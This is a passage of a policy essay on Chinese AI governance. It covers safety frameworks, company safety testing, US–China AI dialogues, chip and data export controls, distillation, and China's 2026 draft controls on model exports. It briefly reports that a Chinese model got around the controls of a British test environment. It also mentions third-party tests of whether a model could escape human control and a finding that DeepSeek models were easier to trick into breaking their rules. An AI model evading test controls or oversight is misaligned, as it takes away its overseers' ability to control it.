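Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks on AI, if at all, and Xi had now featured it prominently. In Lu's view, Chinese officials had treated the dangers of advanced models as distant while their own models lagged, but now that those models were approaching the frontier, China needed to engage with safety to be credible abroad. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

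A few weeks later, in August, a Chinese model got around the controls of a British test environment, which made the danger seem less limited to foreign models. The model was Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot had released around the time of the conference.

Costigan was more interested in the intended audience. The planning agency had promised to contribute "global public scientific goods to the Global South", and the CAC's new initiative on AI agents had a section on respecting different models of governance. Costigan thought these offers would appeal to countries that have no frontier laboratories and fear being shut out of the AI economy. But Beijing might not honor them if they conflicted with its political interests. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese ones, and Costigan could not imagine Beijing supporting that in the name of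 diversity.

The most concrete offer was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had backed at the 2025 conference and China established in Shanghai a year later. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries toward Chinese AI. China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations had not been very successful, and Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join before calling this one a success.

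Schaefer also made the clearest forecast about China's domestic policy, which was that Xi's speech would probably lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter rules on what Chinese providers could release.

### What developers have to do

The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closest to imposing a new duty. Regulators told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behavior. They listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, The Straits Times reported, but leave the choice to the company.

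The government issued a third edition of the safety framework in September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes loss of control as an addition in this edition, but the framework had included it since 2024. The newer warning is about self-improvement. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to foresee and control it. The committee also added an appendix on managing the risks of agents. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and its opening principles still make promoting AI innovation the "first priority"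 (第一要务).

Government testing is at an early stage too. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false output presented as fact). These are everyday product faults, which are very different from the risk of an AI that seeks power.

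Chinese companies have disclosed little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also includes years when few people asked for such reports, so it is a poor guide to recent practice.

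That practice seems to have changed in the fall of 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek, which had not joined the 2025 pledge, hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages.

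So Schaefer was right about the direction, at least for testing. But these were the companies' own decisions, and some may have had commercial motives. For example, Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, which also makes it easier to charge for. Chinese developers still do not appear to be legally required to test a frontier model for loss of control before release. The planned legislation on the full life cycle of AI could require this.

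There is even less public information about funding. No one seems to have published a figure for what the Chinese government spends on frontier AI safety, so it is hard to tell whether it has backed Xi's words with money.

### The dialogue with Washington

Some of the safety talk is also meant for the United States. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and two months later Ryan Hass and Webster proposed an agenda for them in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They worried that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, and that the talks would turn into a ritual exchange of complaints. They wanted the two governments to choose a few specific problems.

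Hass and Webster suggested that the United States and China set common expectations for testing military AI systems before use, and reach an early agreement that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also proposed that the two countries make their labels for AI-generated content compatible and share data on problems such as climate and disease, using techniques that protect sensitive information. They wanted to keep American export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance off the agenda, because neither government would give way on them.

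The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the two countries later agreed to limit the use of AI in the control of nuclear weapons. This agreement was close to the early win Hass and Webster had hoped for. But the governments then went two years without another AI safety dialogue, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, while experts from China and the West kept meeting unofficially.

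Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended keeping the talks narrow and leaving export controls out, much as Hass and Webster did. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted each delegation to include technical experts as well as senior officials, a lesson they drew from Geneva.

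At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Neither side seemed eager to slow down. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, and an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

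Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the item closest to a duty on developers, but the two governments did not include it in their announced results. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary, as Thorbecke quotes it, was vaguer and referred only to preventing AI's security risks and keeping it "always under human control". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the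 G20 summit in Miami.

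## Export controls on chips, data and AI models

Hass and Webster wanted to leave export controls out of the US–China talks on AI because neither government would compromise on them. Both governments have kept revising their controls. The United States mainly restricts exports of chips and the machines that make them. China restricts the transfer of data and technology abroad, and in October 2026 it proposed restricting transfers of some AI models too.

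### How the American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department introduced the controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a license, which the bureau normally refuses for sales of the most powerful chips to China. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to some products made outside the United States.

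Since then, American policy has gone back and forth. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China to stay within the export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider license applications for the more powerful H200 case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that an independent American laboratory test the chips, that the exporter show no American customer will have to wait longer, and that shipments of a chip to China not exceed half of what US customers have received.

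A commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The most advanced American chips remain banned.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The bureau issued a rule against this in November 2026. The rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on.

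*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China's customs service records where a server was made, and Taiwan's records where it was sent, so most of these servers must have gone through other countries. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. This is good evidence that restricted chips reached China in large numbers, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is harder to check because it rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis has not published.

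### The case for the controls and China's response

The best argument for the controls is that hardware is the part of AI the United States can withhold. Researchers publish their methods, and anyone can copy a file of model weights, but a developer without enough chips can't train as large a model, run as many experiments or serve as many users.

Some Chinese founders describe such a shortage. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of American computing power, which put it two years behind. Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity was still limited.

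The controls may not explain all of this. Cheung and Wang also report that China's largest technology companies together spent less than $40 billion on AI in 2025, while the four biggest American ones spent at least $350 billion. With budgets that small, Chinese companies would have had less computing power even in an open market. But they also had less reason to budget for chips they could not buy.

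The main argument against the controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chips. In the May 2025 DigiChina Forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo called Xi's demand for homegrown chips and basic software "a direct response" to a threat that Chinese leaders probably saw as existential. His example of American pressure was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have given Washington a veto over where advanced AI could be developed. The Trump administration announced later that month that it would drop the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

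Triolo's reading is plausible, but the American chip controls can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese commentators were already worried about dependence on Cisco and Microsoft before 2013. The controls probably made an old goal more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Liang told investors that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from its CUDA software.

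Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw more continuity. She thought DeepSeek's success had not changed Xi's commitment to the "new whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state supplies organization and resources but leaves breakthroughs to the market. She also thought Beijing saw AI as a competition it could win through adoption. After ChatGPT, it had worked on market reform and on making data and computing power available across the country, rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen companies trying to build AGI.

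Later events mostly support Loke. Beijing has kept pushing for cheap AI in ordinary industries, where a model a few months behind the best may be good enough. This could make the controls matter less than their supporters hope. But adoption also requires chips, because a model uses computing power every time it answers a question.

### "Beyond DeepSeek"

DigiChina writes about the American controls mostly when they help explain something in China. None of its newsletter issues from 2023 to May 2025 has the controls in its title. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief on open-weight models that DigiChina published with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, does mention them. Caroline Meinhardt, Sabina Nong and Webster wrote it with two Stanford computer scientists, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning.

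The brief argues that many Chinese developers besides DeepSeek release strong models. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on December 4, 2025. The top Chinese models officially tied for first place with closed American models, though with slightly lower scores.

Chinese models were also spreading. They made up 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American models. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new models that developers adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models.

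Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game leaderboards and often report their own benchmark scores. Download counts don't reliably measure use, because a developer may download a model and never use it, or download it once and use it to serve millions of people. So the evidence for wide interest in Chinese models is better than the evidence for wide use.

The brief connects Chinese interest in efficient models to the shortage of chips under American export controls. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", a design that makes a model cheaper to train and run by activating only part of it for each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them at a time. However, the French company Mistral had also used the design, with no American controls to work around, so Chinese developers may well have adopted it just to save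 money.

The brief discusses four policy implications:

- **Access and dependence.** Cheap Chinese models could reduce other countries' reliance on American companies. A country that runs them on a Chinese company's cloud would become dependent on that company instead.
- **Governance.** The models could spread Chinese censorship, and people who use the developers' own apps may send their data to China. Running a model locally mostly solves the second problem.
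- **Safety.** A US government test found DeepSeek's models 12 times as easy, on average, to trick into breaking their rules as comparable American ones.
- **Competition.** DeepSeek's success probably made Washington more willing to accept the risks of open models. The White House endorsed them in July 2025, and OpenAI released two the following month.

Webster and his coauthors want any policy for competing with China to start from detailed evidence of how people use the models, and they oppose unnecessary limits on work with Chinese laboratories. They do not say whether the United States should keep its chip controls. Together with Webster's earlier advice to keep the controls out of negotiations, this suggests that he treats them as a lasting condition to plan around. His introduction to the 2025 Forum describes them as "designed to slow China's advances" without saying whether they had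 done so.

### What a small gap can show

According to the brief's evidence, the best Chinese models were almost level with closed American ones in December 2025. Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in blind tests of frontend coding (writing the part of a website that users see) in July 2026. Some people in the industry doubt that China has caught up. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, argued in January 2026 that the gap in performance and computing power may not have narrowed at all.

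Even if Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, that does not show that four years of export controls have failed. Their effect depends on how good Chinese models would have been otherwise, which nobody can observe. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories might have been level with American ones or ahead of them.

The size of the gap also reveals little about its causes. If Chinese developers trained their models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, that would point to weak enforcement and even support the claim that American hardware matters. If they managed with fewer or worse chips, that would count against the controls. Both probably happened, and benchmark scores can't separate their effects.

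Benchmarks also compare only the best models each side has made available. A country with a twentieth of the computing power might train one excellent model but struggle to run it for hundreds of millions of people or to test as many ideas for the next one. So a gap of a few months in benchmark scores would not contradict Liang's two-year figure, which refers to a shortage of computing power.

Supporters of the controls could use these arguments to explain away any gap, however small. A better test than the gap would be how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because the controls directly limit that. By that measure, Liang's 5 percent suggests some success and the leak through Southeast Asia suggests some failure, but both figures are uncertain.

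### Distillation

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

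Distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can get a hard answer once and reuse it many times. It is legal and common elsewhere too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. In Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

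Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread but don't settle how much it contributed. The papers Reuters describes mostly report using it to improve small models or particular skills. A developer cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities through distillation, which also still requires computing power.

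If the US official is right, chip controls alone could never keep the gap wide, because Chinese labs could still learn from American models. Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that American developers were also building products on Chinese open models by July 2026.

### Chinese controls on chips and data

China has restricted American technology too. In 2023 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, as it had done with DiDi. That April, Webster asked in DigiChina's newsletter whether such reviews would remain granular or become a way to ban entire companies. In May the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, but it did not ban the company from the rest of the Chinese market.

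Besides restricting incoming products through the Micron review, China limits what data can leave the country, though it has recently loosened these rules. DigiChina's *Moving Data, Moving Target* (October 2024) examines the data transfer rules that the CAC issued in March 2024 to replace a cumbersome regime from 2022. Foreign observers and Chinese legal scholars saw the new rules as a significant move to ease cross-border business. Some companies got relief, but the essay stresses the uncertainties that remained. Another DigiChina report from 2024, *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, covers the barriers and safeguards that both governments had been accumulating.

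### The October 2026 proposal

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for uses such as national defense. It could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

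Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft controls exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps or an API, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers could require permission. The public comment period closed on November 15. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies while the draft was pending.

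The Chinese draft targets AI models and the knowledge behind them, whereas the American chip rules don't limit what Chinese developers may do with a finished model. Washington has also tried controlling access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions.

### Will China keep releasing open models?

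Three months before the draft, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer gave two reasons why Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models openly. Training costs keep growing, which makes paid, closed models more tempting, and stronger models are more dangerous to release. But Xi had repeated China's commitment to open source, and Schaefer thought Beijing saw a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while they lacked cheap American alternatives.

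Rebecca Arcesati cited media reports that some restrictions on access to Chinese open models could be coming. She was unsure whether Beijing was worried about AI that does not do what its makers intend, or about losing technology and know-how to foreigners.

The draft gives some support to both views. It adds restrictions but exempts open source, which suggests that Schaefer was right that Beijing did not want to give it up yet. The commerce ministry mentioned national security, misuse and keeping AI under human control as reasons. Its list also includes software for finding security flaws and generating malicious code, which fits a concern about misuse. But 12 of the 40 technologies are for solar power, where loss of human control is not the issue. In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts speak of preventing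 the outflow of core technologies. Fear of technology leaking abroad therefore seems to explain the whole list better than fear of the models does, even if both influenced the part on AI.

The open-source exception is less clear for future models. Moonshot already published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, but a company publishing a new model of that size might first need a license. The ministry says that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for an automatic one. How officials use automatic licensing will probably matter more than the 2-trillion threshold.

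Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed a tiered system in which developers could release basic models after a filing and frontier models after a security assessment, but in principle could not release models that bear on national security. Cheung and Wang think this kind of system is gaining support.
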